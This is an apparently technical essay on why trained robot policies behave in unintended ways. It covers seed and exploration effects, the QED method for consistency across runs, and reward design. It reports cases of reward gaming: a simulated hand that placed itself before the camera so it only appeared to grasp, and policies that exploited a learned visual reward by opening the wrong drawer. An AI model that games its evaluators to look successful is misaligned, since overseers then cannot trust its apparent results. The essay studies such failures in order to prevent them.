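Cowling trained four SmolVLA policies on the same demonstrations, and they differed in how often the arm started to move. In reinforcement learning, the policy's exploratory actions are also random, and randomness can affect behaviour in two ways.

If several solutions earn about the same reward, the random draws in a training run can determine which one the policy learns (a seed effect). Exploratory noise can also change which solution earns the most during training, because some solutions tolerate random actions better than others. This exploration effect tends to favour the same solution whatever the seed.

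Retraining with new seeds reveals only seed effects. To find an exploration effect, an engineer also has to change the noise level.

### Walking beside a cliff

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task isolates an effect of exploration. A learner crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for every step, and stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps.

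The learner takes the step it rates best 90% of the time and otherwise steps in a random direction. With four directions, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each square on the edge. Over ten such squares, the chance of a fall is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. A route one row farther from the edge takes two more steps, but the learner then falls only if it takes two random steps toward the cliff in quick succession, and the chance of that during the crossing is below 1%.

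Whether the learner takes the detour depends on how it updates its estimates. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated total future reward for taking step $a$ from square $s$. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to square $s'$, two standard methods move $Q(s,a)$ towards different targets:

- Q-learning: $r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$
- Sarsa: $r + Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the step that the learner actually takes next

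Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the best step always follows, so they ignore falls caused by later random steps. It learns the route along the edge and sometimes falls off during training. Sarsa includes the random steps in its estimates and learns a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid. It collects more reward than Q-learning during training, but its route would be worse if no steps were random.

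Both methods use the same reward, which has no term for distance from the edge, so the safety margin is emergent. The margin also depends on how often steps are random. When less than about 0.7% of steps are random, the edge route is better for both methods, because falls then reduce the reward less on average than the two extra steps would. If the share of random steps shrinks gradually to zero, Sarsa learns the edge route too.

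### Training with noise, deploying without it

Like Sarsa, PPO evaluates actions by the results of the current policy, including its random exploration. Engineers often switch this exploration off before they deploy a policy, as Zhou and colleagues did with the network under the divided table. The policy may then keep a margin that it needed only during training. In Fischer and colleagues' model, by contrast, the motor noise was part of the simulated arm and remained after training.

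An unnecessary margin may be harmless, and on a real robot it can help. But switching off the noise can also make a policy worse. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) proves that lowering the noise does not guarantee an improvement, even for the policy that is best at the original noise level.

Suppose a finger has to press either of two buttons. Each button is 1 cm wide, and their centres are 1 cm to the left and right of a midpoint. Exploratory noise moves the finger sideways with a standard deviation of 1 cm.

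| Aim | Hits with noise of 1 cm | Hits with noise of 0.5 cm | Hits without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the buttons | 48% | 31% | 0% |
| Centre of one button | 44% | 68% | 100% |

With 1 cm of noise, the best policy aims at the gap between the buttons, because a random error in either direction may hit one. The same policy misses every time if the noise is removed.

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) gives a bound for the worst case. For some problems, switching off the noise leaves the policy short of the best noiseless one by at least

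$$0.28\,L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $d$ the number of commands and $L$ a limit on how steeply the return can change with the commands. In such a problem, doubling the noise doubles this minimum loss.

In experiments with simulated robots in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the gap in energy use between the noisy and noiseless versions of a policy also grew with the noise used in training. Part of this gap is expected, because random commands themselves use energy.

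### Two averages from one recipe

Seed effects first attracted attention because they made research results unreliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten policies to make a simulated cheetah run. They used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and changed only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed significantly (t-test, p = 0.0016).

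Both groups came from the same training setup, so the difference must be due to chance. If the two curves had been labelled as different algorithms, readers would have concluded that one algorithm was better.

Few researchers at the time trained enough policies to rule this out. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own. Some researchers reported only their best runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions codebases that search for the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) reported that individual models trained with the same recipe to play Atari video games had different distributions of scores, which affects the choice of a model.

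The problem also affects comparisons between rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that can decline to act, compares two rewards with three seeds each. Its measure of behavioural dependence was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for one reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the other. With only one run per reward, either reward could have had the higher value.

### Dropping the peg above the hole

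Policies from different seeds can also earn similar rewards in different ways. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated arm to pick up a peg and insert it in a hole. The attempts began in many different situations, such as with the gripper far from the peg, the peg already in the gripper, or the peg partly in the hole.

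The reward increases when the gripper approaches the peg, when the peg approaches its goal, and when the insertion succeeds. It decreases for large or abrupt commands, fast joint movements and unsafe states. It does not specify how the robot should turn the peg the right way round.

Some seeds produced policies that dropped the peg above the hole and grasped it again in a new orientation. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot, because it depended on precise timing, including the exact moment of release, and the simulation only approximated the real gripper's motion.

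Yin and colleagues therefore trained several policies with different seeds and tested each in simulation, adding random noise to its commands. They selected the policy that succeeded most often. This test favours policies with some room for error. They made success under noise an explicit criterion but did not specify how the robot should turn the peg.

They report that success under noise "correlates well" with real-world performance, but they do not give a correlation coefficient or the number of policies they compared. The number of policies matters because, with five, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

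The results on the real arm provide only indirect support. Yin and colleagues trained a second network to imitate an expert policy from camera images, using 80,000 simulated attempts. On the real arm, this network inserted the peg in 35 of 41 attempts, but in 26 of those 35 it repeated a grasp or an insertion. The counts do not separate deliberate-looking drops from ordinary failed grasps, and Yin and colleagues report no comparison with policies that failed the noise test.

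Training one camera-based network took about two days on one GPU, so a test in simulation that takes little compute would be useful. To check the test, one could choose four experts with clearly different scores under noise, train a network from each, and run all four networks on the real arm. If the noise test had no predictive value, the ranking of the experts by noise score would exactly match the ranking of their networks on the arm only one time in 24.

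Command noise may also fail to expose other weaknesses, such as a policy's dependence on the simulator's version of friction. Some policies turned the peg by pushing it against the back of the hole. Yin and colleagues found that such strategies often failed on the real robot because contact there differed slightly from contact in simulation.

Choosing the best seed for a robot is legitimate, since an engineer has to deploy only one policy. However, the chosen policy's success rate is weak evidence of what the next run with the same training setup would produce.

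### Measuring how far runs differ

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to make different runs produce similar policies in the first place. To measure the differences, they train ten policies that differ only in their seeds, run all of them, and collect the states they visit. In each state, they compare the probabilities that every pair of policies assigns to the possible actions. The measure is

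$$\mathcal{V} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}D(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(\pi_j\,\|\,\pi_i)\right], \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For continuous commands, an integral replaces the sum.

The states come from the policies themselves because the states a robot visits are part of its behaviour. A policy that hops reaches different states from one that walks, so the measure compares two training methods on different sets of states. It also doesn't measure how well the policies perform. A method that always produced the same useless policy would score a perfect zero, so Hussing and colleagues report the return as well.

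A low divergence can also come from randomness alone. Suppose two policies draw a command from normal distributions whose averages differ by 0.2. If both have a standard deviation of 0.02, the divergence is $0.2^2/(2 \times 0.02^2) = 50$. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.5, even though the averages still differ by the same amount.

### Temperature and disagreement

Hussing and colleagues build on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the family that includes soft actor-critic (SAC) with its bonus for varied actions. The weight of this bonus is the temperature $\alpha$. With a finite set of actions, the best policy has the Boltzmann form,

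$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the action with the highest value estimate. A high temperature makes all actions nearly equally likely.

Suppose one training run produces value estimates of 1.0 and 0.9 for two actions, and a second run produces estimates of 0.9 and 1.0 for the same two actions. The estimates for each action differ by only 0.1, but a different action ranks higher in each run.

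| Temperature | First action, run 1 | First action, run 2 | KL divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 10.0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.46 | 2 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.005 | 0.2 |

The two policies are nearly opposite at a temperature of 0.01 and nearly the same at 1, even though the value estimates have not changed.

The last column comes from a theorem in the paper. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two runs' estimates in a state. The proof has three steps:

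1. For any action, the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is the difference in value estimates divided by $\alpha$, plus the logarithm of the ratio between the two sums in the denominators.
2. The first part is at most $\Delta/\alpha$. Each term in one sum is at most $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$ times the matching term in the other, so the second part is also at most $\Delta/\alpha$.
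3. The KL divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it is at most $2\Delta/\alpha$.

Setting the temperature to at least $\Delta/\kappa$ therefore keeps the divergence below $2\kappa$, for any $\kappa$ the engineer chooses. The bonus for variety brings the runs closer together without any exchange of policies, because it pulls each one towards the uniform policy, which chooses every action with equal probability.

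A second theorem shows that such policies need not stay random. If the two runs share a temperature that rises and falls with their disagreement, both the disagreement and the temperature fall as the runs learn. The value estimates then approach the correct values, apart from an error that depends on the lowest temperature allowed.

These guarantees apply to policies that keep choosing actions at random. If an engineer switches off the randomness so that the policy always takes the most probable action, run 1 in the example takes the first action every time and run 2 takes the second, at every temperature in the table. Two training runs with similar action probabilities can therefore produce different behaviour in a robot deployed without randomness.

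### One run, two critics

A single training run can't calculate $\Delta$, because it has no access to the value estimates of other runs. SAC, however, already trains two critics on the same data. Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), the algorithm that Hussing and colleagues propose, uses the difference between them as a substitute. In each state, it works as follows:

1. Draw eight actions from the current policy.
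2. Calculate how far apart the two critics' estimates are for each action.
3. Combine the eight differences into an average that gives extra weight to the larger ones. (This is the expectile in the name.)
4. Divide the result by $kd$, where $d$ is the number of commands and $k$ is a constant that the engineer sets. This gives the temperature, subject to a floor and a ceiling.

The temperature has a lower limit, which is the value ordinary SAC would use, and an upper limit of 0.2. For a robot with six motors and $k = 0.2$, a disagreement of 0.12 between the critics gives a temperature of 0.1. As the disagreement shrinks, the temperature falls to its lower limit. When the disagreement exceeds 0.24, the temperature stays at 0.2, and the proportionality that the theorem requires no longer holds.

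Hussing and colleagues tested this substitute on 18 tasks. Disagreement between critics early in training predicted disagreement between seeds well ($R^2$ = 0.77), so the critics can identify the tasks on which seeds will differ. QED also relies on the critics to identify the states within a task where seeds will differ, which is a stronger assumption. Two critics trained on the same experience can agree about a state where a critic from a run with different experience would disagree.

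High temperatures also carry a risk, as a small example in the paper shows. An agent could choose any number between −5 and 5, and the reward peaked at −2 and 2. Its stored data covered only actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, it learned to choose actions near the peak at −2. At 0.15, it considered many actions missing from the data, where the critic's estimates were far too high. The policy drifted towards those actions and away from both peaks.

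For this reason, Hussing and colleagues added QED to two algorithms that limit such errors. One is SAC with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network so the estimates can't grow without limit. The other, MAD-SAC, also trains its critics on data from a learned model of the environment.

### Results on 18 tasks

The tasks came from a standard set of simulated control problems, including balancing a pole, reaching with a two-joint arm, and walking. Each method trained ten policies per task for two million steps.

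QED reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 for both algorithms. With a suitable $k$, the return did not fall. Smaller values of $k$ raise the temperature and make the runs more alike, but at the lowest divergence MAD-SAC lost roughly 5% of its return and SAC lost more than 10%. Part of this loss comes from slower learning, because the policy has to keep exploring until its critics' estimates agree.

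The spread in returns between runs also narrowed, but only for MAD-SAC, where the confidence interval around the typical return narrowed by up to half. With SAC, some runs became unstable and failed to learn, so the spread did not shrink. Similar policies therefore do not guarantee similar returns unless training is stable.

A high fixed temperature also made runs more alike, but at the lowest divergence the average return was about 7% lower than with QED. This supports lowering the temperature as the critics come to agree.

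Wider action distributions alone could produce the hundredfold fall in divergence, so it doesn't mean that the robots behaved a hundred times more alike. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the actions of different MAD-SAC policies over 100 steps. This distance dropped considerably with QED, which is better evidence that the behaviour itself became more similar.

The researchers also filmed three runs of a simulated cheetah for 25 steps from the same starting state. With ordinary MAD-SAC, one policy began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. With QED, all three began with a wide jump. The example is easy to interpret, but it covers only three runs on a task they picked because QED worked fairly well on it.

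On tasks with more commands, it was harder to get both high return and similar behaviour. The divergence often stayed above 1, which Hussing and colleagues consider an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps. This difficulty is a concern for a seven-joint arm. The researchers did not test QED on a real robot.

### What consistency buys

If training is consistent across seeds, engineers who test one policy also learn something about the next policy from the same recipe. This helps when they change a reward and retrain. If the new policy moves more smoothly, they can be more confident that the improvement came from the new reward rather than from a different seed.

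Repeatable behaviour can still be undesirable. If the arm had learned to drop the peg above the hole with every seed, training would have been consistent, but every policy would have been prone to fail on the real robot. Yin and colleagues could select a better policy only because their runs differed.

Suppose three training runs in ten produce a behaviour that works on the real robot. Five independent runs then have an 83% chance of producing at least one that works. If every run produces the same behaviour, and that behaviour has a 30% chance of working, the chance stays at 30% however many runs there are. Hussing and colleagues leave open when engineers should preserve this diversity. Varied runs seem more useful while an engineer is still looking for a good behaviour, and consistent runs once the engineer has found one.

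QED uses the uniform policy as its anchor, so it can't preserve a behaviour that an engineer has chosen. A more general version of the method can use any policy as the reference and penalises divergence from it. With the selected peg policy as the reference, retraining would favour the way that policy already turns the peg.

QED strengthens SAC's entropy bonus wherever the critics disagree, so variety is intentional. The bonus pulls the policy toward a uniform distribution over actions, and even this uniform anchor is a specification, because what counts as uniform depends on the action space. Making every joint movement equally likely does not make every hand movement equally likely, so the same algorithm would have a different anchor if the policy commanded the hand.

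The bonus can also produce an exploration effect, because it favours behaviours that still work when the actions vary. The cheetah's wide jump may be such a behaviour, though Hussing and colleagues did not test this. Training with a different anchor, such as one that favours small commands, would help to find out. If all the runs then produced the same new gait, the choice of anchor would be at least part of the reason for the jump.

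## Behaviour that scores well but was not wanted

Retraining with new seeds doesn't help if the reward favours behaviour its designers didn't intend. In an example from Sadikoglu and colleagues, a four-legged robot drags its hind legs. Its designers want a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, but they reward forward motion, which the robot can also achieve by pulling itself along on its front legs.

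Suppose a robot is rewarded for forward speed and learns a dragging gait instead of a trot. The speed is intentional because the reward specifies it, and the dragging is emergent, even though both are part of the same motion. These labels don't show whether the reward favours dragging or training failed to find a trot that would have earned more.

### Scoring the behaviour that the designers wanted

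An engineer can distinguish these cases by calculating the reward the wanted behaviour would have earned. This requires an example of that behaviour, such as a trot produced by a hand-written controller in the same simulator. Suppose the reward is average forward speed, and the dragging robot moves at 0.5 m/s.

| Speed of the trot | Which earns more | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | Dragging | The reward is wrong |
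| 0.5 m/s | Neither | The reward leaves the choice open |
| 0.7 m/s | Trotting | Training fell short |

In the first case, better training would only produce faster dragging. In the second, the engineer can add a reward term for the gait, much as a smoothness penalty specifies smoothness. In the third, the engineer should change the training before changing the reward.

The third result is the most certain, because a single trot that earns more reward proves that training missed a better solution. This result doesn't prove that the reward is right, since some other unwanted gait might earn more than either. The first result depends on how good the example trot is. A clumsy trot at 0.4 m/s is weak evidence against the reward if a better trot could reach 0.7 m/s. If the robot trains with random exploratory actions, the engineer should also score both gaits with that randomness on, since it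 can change which one earns more.

Designers have to compare behaviours by the total reward each earns over a whole attempt. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found that the experts typically judged one action in one situation at a time. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step in which it holds a peg near a hole, and 20 points for inserting the peg, which ends the attempt. In any single step, inserting the peg earns far more than hovering. But a robot that hovers for 100 steps earns 100 points, while one that hovers for 10 steps and then inserts the peg earns 30.

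Booth and colleagues explain that designers often use such step-by-step rewards because the true measure of a task, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, can be hard to learn from. Their experiments also confirmed that people can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. If an engineer adjusts a reward until one algorithm produces good behaviour, another algorithm may still learn the hovering that the first missed. Good behaviour after training is therefore limited evidence that the reward is right.

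### A hand in front of the camera

Designers can also learn a reward from people's judgements instead of writing one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system, developed with DeepMind. A person repeatedly watched two video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one closer to the goal. The algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the policy to increase that reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand for the same task, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

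In another task, the robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The two behaviours looked alike in the clips, so the judges' choices gave no basis for the learned reward to score a real grasp higher. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

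### Opening the wrong drawer

Some engineers now replace the human judge with a visual reward model, a neural network that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. They can't tell what such a network rewards by reading it, as they could with a formula, so they can only find out by having it score examples.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, did this for a simulated arm told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm, and a wrong-object failure if it didn't but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

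The researchers trained a diffusion policy on demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with PPO using one of two rewards. One reward was the success probability that a model called Robometer assigned to eight images of the attempt. The other was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They did five training runs with each reward and tested every final policy on the same 512 simulated attempts. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

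| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) | Change in Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 |
| Measured completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 |

The Robometer score rose more than twice as much in the runs trained with Robometer as in the completion runs, but verified success rose less. Wrong-object failures increased by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the completion runs. If the choice of reward made no difference, chance would separate the two groups this completely one time in 126.

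The same thing happened on a real Franka arm. It opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before fine-tuning, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after completion training, with 120 trials in each condition.

Changing the instruction showed that Robometer's scores reflected whether the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer to open. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than attempts that opened the top one.

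### When the wanted behaviour scores slightly higher

Before fine-tuning, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. On these averages, the scoring test narrowly returns "training fell short", which is true but doesn't explain why wrong-object failures became more common.

The reason is that both outcomes scored far above the remaining failures, in which the robot made little progress. The averages imply a score of about 0.18 for these. Luo and colleagues describe training as reweighting the initial policy's attempts:

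$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of an attempt $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If every attempt earns the average score for its outcome and $\beta$ is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 23%, while low-scoring failures become less common.

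Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average score of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any attempt, so its average score of 0.61 should be compared with the overall average of 0.32. Luo and colleagues applied this rule in nine studies and predicted the result correctly in all of them, making seven of the predictions before training. Applying the rule takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run.

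In one version of a cube-stacking task, a stack with the wrong cube received a higher reward (0.67) than a stack with the right one (0.55). The scoring test alone shows that this reward was flawed. Training increased the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%.

Strong optimisation depends more on the highest scores than on averages. In a drawer study with a different starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues also trained a simpler controller that only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. In one run, its average Robometer score rose from 0.39 to 0.81, while successes fell from 11 to 2 out of 32 and wrong-object failures rose from 4 to 28. Engineers should therefore compare the highest-scoring examples of each behaviour as well as typical ones.

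The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only because most failures were easy to recognise. For wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows mathematically that a reward model with a low error on its data can still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because optimising the policy changes the situations the model has to score.

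### Multiplying the reward by a verifier

Luo and colleagues next multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a verifier, a small classifier that estimates from the robot's camera images whether the task succeeded. They trained it on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. An attempt that scores 0.70 from Robometer but 0.05 from the verifier receives a reward of only 0.035.

The test used the second starting policy, which succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6%. The table shows the changes after training.

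| Training reward | Runs | Success (points) | Wrong-object failures (points) | Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 | +0.061 |
| Robometer × verifier | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 | +0.096 |
| Verifier alone | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 | +0.058 |

With the verifier, success rose almost twice as much, and wrong-object failures stopped increasing but did not become reliably rarer. Multiplying by Robometer added nothing measurable to the verifier's results, so the improvement seems to come from the verifier. Its training examples included policies that researchers had already optimised against learned rewards, and it might not detect kinds of failure missing from those examples.

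Another remedy needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and sends them to Robometer. An attempt that moved only the upper drawer then looks as if nothing happened. Three training runs from the original starting policy with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. Cancelling the reward whenever another drawer moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

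### Searching for a better reward program

These repairs keep the robot from earning credit for the wrong object. A trot needs a reward for leg coordination, which is easier to recognise than to write down. Sadikoglu and colleagues automated the search for such rewards with their system, ROOT:

1. A language model writes several reward programs, and PPO trains a new policy with each.
2. A video model watches the policies and describes how their motion differs from the request.
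3. The system stores each program, policy and description in a tree that records which program each new one revises.
4. Language models propose and criticise changes, choose an earlier program to revise, and write the next one.

The system can therefore return to an earlier, partly successful reward if a later change makes the motion worse. The researchers compared it with five other reward-design methods on seven tasks using four simulated robots. The gait scores below measure how closely the motion matched the request. For the last two tasks, the score is speed multiplied by survival.

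| Task | ROOT | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, trot | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| Unitree Go2, pace | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| Unitree Go2, canter | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Ant, sideways crab crawl | 47.7% | 65.2% |
| Ant, spider creep | 35.5% | 54.4% |
| Hopper, fast hopping | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| HalfCheetah, fast running | 6.99 | 7.08 |

ROOT came first or second on every task, but each figure comes from one selected policy. The three evaluation seeds varied only the test, so repeating the search could reverse the smaller differences. People who compared videos of the canter and the two Ant gaits preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of their decisions, from almost no preference to a moderate one.

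The stored history seems to matter a great deal. On the same three gaits, removing the history cut the average score from 51.2% to 10.7%, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 1.9%.

Video feedback can miss faults, as it did with the simulated hand in 2017. Three separate video models rated a trot from another method, Language2Reward, at 4.61 out of 5, almost the same as ROOT's 4.67, but the trot's gait score was only 9.8%. That score multiplies survival, speed tracking, leg coordination and smoothness, so the fault may not have been in the coordination.

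Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran ROOT's trotting policy on a physical Go2, without further training. Over seven or eight trials per controller, the timing of the diagonal legs was more consistent under ROOT's policy than under the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward, but the manufacturer's controller came closer to moving them at the same moment. The recorded foot contacts kept the requested alternating diagonal pattern.

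### Asking about the cat and the stove

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with rewards that leave a choice open because a person's demonstrations taught some features of the task poorly. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a knife's distance from a cat. The robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. The model of the answer is

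$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a trajectory.

Suppose two paths differ only in their distance from the cat, which is 50 cm for one and 10 cm for the other. If the weight on this distance is zero, the paths score the same. Now suppose the weight is equally likely to be +5 or −5 per metre. One answer in favour of the wider path raises the probability of +5 to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. But if the demonstrator happened to pass close to the cat, the robot may start out 95% sure of −5. The same two answers then raise the probability of +5 to only 28% and 74%.

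Merker and colleagues therefore correct the robot's starting belief. They keep what the robot learned well from the demonstrations, discard what it inferred about poorly taught features, and set the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. The robot then asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

In simulations with known rewards, the corrected belief recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions, averaged over 20 cases. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved the result after ten questions, and using both worked best. But in simulations with only one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first and then made the results worse. Answers about only the cat do not show how much its distance should matter relative to everything else.

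The researchers also had a Franka arm carry a knife through a kitchen, using a reward learned offline in a simulation of the room. When the demonstrations had not accounted for the cat or the stove, the arm still took paths closer to that object after ten questions under the standard method. With the corrected belief, it stayed clear of both. When the missing feature was the blade's direction, the two methods produced similar behaviour.

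The method can only recover features already on its list, and it depends on how the list defines them. In the kitchen, the stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so a path could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well.

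## Finding unspecified behaviour before a robot is deployed

Engineers found most of the behaviour described so far by running a finished controller and measuring or watching what it did. Before a robot works near people, they need to look for such behaviour deliberately, in more situations than they could set up by hand.

### Why the objective is not enough

Many motions usually satisfy an objective equally well, and which one the robot performs depends on random draws in training or planning. Small differences can also grow during a run, because each action changes the next input. If two runs start 1 mm apart and the gap grows by 5% per step, they are about 13 cm apart after 100 steps, enough to pass on opposite sides of a chair leg. A controller can also shrink such gaps, as a contracting velocity field does. Zhou and colleagues consider it implausible to derive these effects mathematically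 for most controllers, because the joint space has many dimensions and a learned network can be a black box.

A robot may also be used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, trained a grasping policy on more than 3,000 demonstrations, with the objects in many different places. It succeeded about 65% of the time under the usual conditions. Changing the height of the table cut this to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made hardly any difference, which is the opposite of what many people would have guessed.

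### Tasks that are both likely and telling

RoCUS, the method that Zhou and colleagues used on the Panda arm and in the square arena, searches for tasks in which the robot shows a chosen behaviour. An engineer supplies a distribution of tasks $\pi(t)$, a behaviour measure $b(\tau,t)$ and a target value $b^*$, such as a deviation of zero from a straight line.

The distribution matters because the most extreme case is often irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car for New York City. A search for the car's worst swerve might return one at 60 mph with a farm animal on the road, a situation it will almost never meet. It is more useful to know about a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards the car.

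Ideally, the method would draw only tasks whose measure equals the target exactly. But almost no task does, so a search would get no signal that it was coming closer. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the target as a reading of $b$ with a normally distributed error, and draw tasks and trajectories in proportion to

$$\pi(t)\;p(\tau\mid t)\;\exp\left(-\frac{(b(\tau,t)-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

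The first factor gives more weight to likely tasks, and the last gives more weight to informative ones. The middle factor is the probability that the controller produces trajectory $\tau$ on task $t$, which matters only if the controller makes random choices.

A good value for the width $\sigma$ depends on the units of the measure, so engineers don't set it directly. They choose a volume $\alpha$, roughly the share of ordinary runs that should count as close to the target, and solve

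$$\int_{b^*-\sqrt{3}\sigma}^{b^*+\sqrt{3}\sigma} p(b)\,db = \alpha,$$

where $p(b)$ is the distribution of the measure over ordinary runs. The $\sqrt{3}$ comes from replacing the normal curve with a flat one, since a uniform distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ extends $\sqrt{3}\sigma$ to each side of its centre.

Suppose the measure is uniform between 0 and 1, the target is 0 and the volume is 0.1. No runs lie below zero, so $\sqrt{3}\sigma = 0.1$ and $\sigma \approx 0.058$. The last factor then has these values:

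| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 |

About 92% of the tasks the method draws will have a value below 0.1. The method also takes into account how likely a task is, so a task with a value of 0 will be drawn less than half as often as one with a value of 0.1 if it is ten times rarer.

Some measures have no natural limit to aim for. For these, the method calculates $b_0$, the number of standard deviations $b$ is above its mean, and converts it into $\beta = 1/(1+e^{-b_0})$. Since $\beta$ always lies between 0 and 1, the engineer can set the target to 1. To find the smallest values of $b$, the engineer reverses its sign first.

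### A random walk through the tasks

RoCUS draws the tasks with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when one can calculate only relative probabilities:

1. Start with a random task and run the controller on it.
2. Change the task slightly at random and run the controller again.
3. Divide the weight of the new task by the weight of the old one. (If the random changes are likelier in one direction than in the other, correct the ratio for this.)
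4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new task. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current task, whether or not it is new, and go back to step 2.

In the uniform example, where all tasks are equally likely, a search at a task with a value of 0.1 always accepts a move to a task at 0.05 and accepts a move to one at 0.15 about 15% of the time. Because it sometimes accepts a worse task, the search can leave one group of tasks and find another.

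On the arm, each change moved the target sideways by a random distance with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the search could jump the 10 cm gap between the left and right target boxes. Without such jumps, it would have returned targets on only one side, whatever the controller did. For the random-tree planner, the search also changed the planner's random configurations, and accepted or rejected them together with the target.

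Each search collected 10,000 samples. Zhou and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 because they may still depend on the starting task. A search took 1 to 3 hours on a consumer computer with one graphics card, or roughly 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per sample. Setting $\sigma$ takes additional runs, because the engineer first has to estimate $p(b)$.

### Keeping the top k

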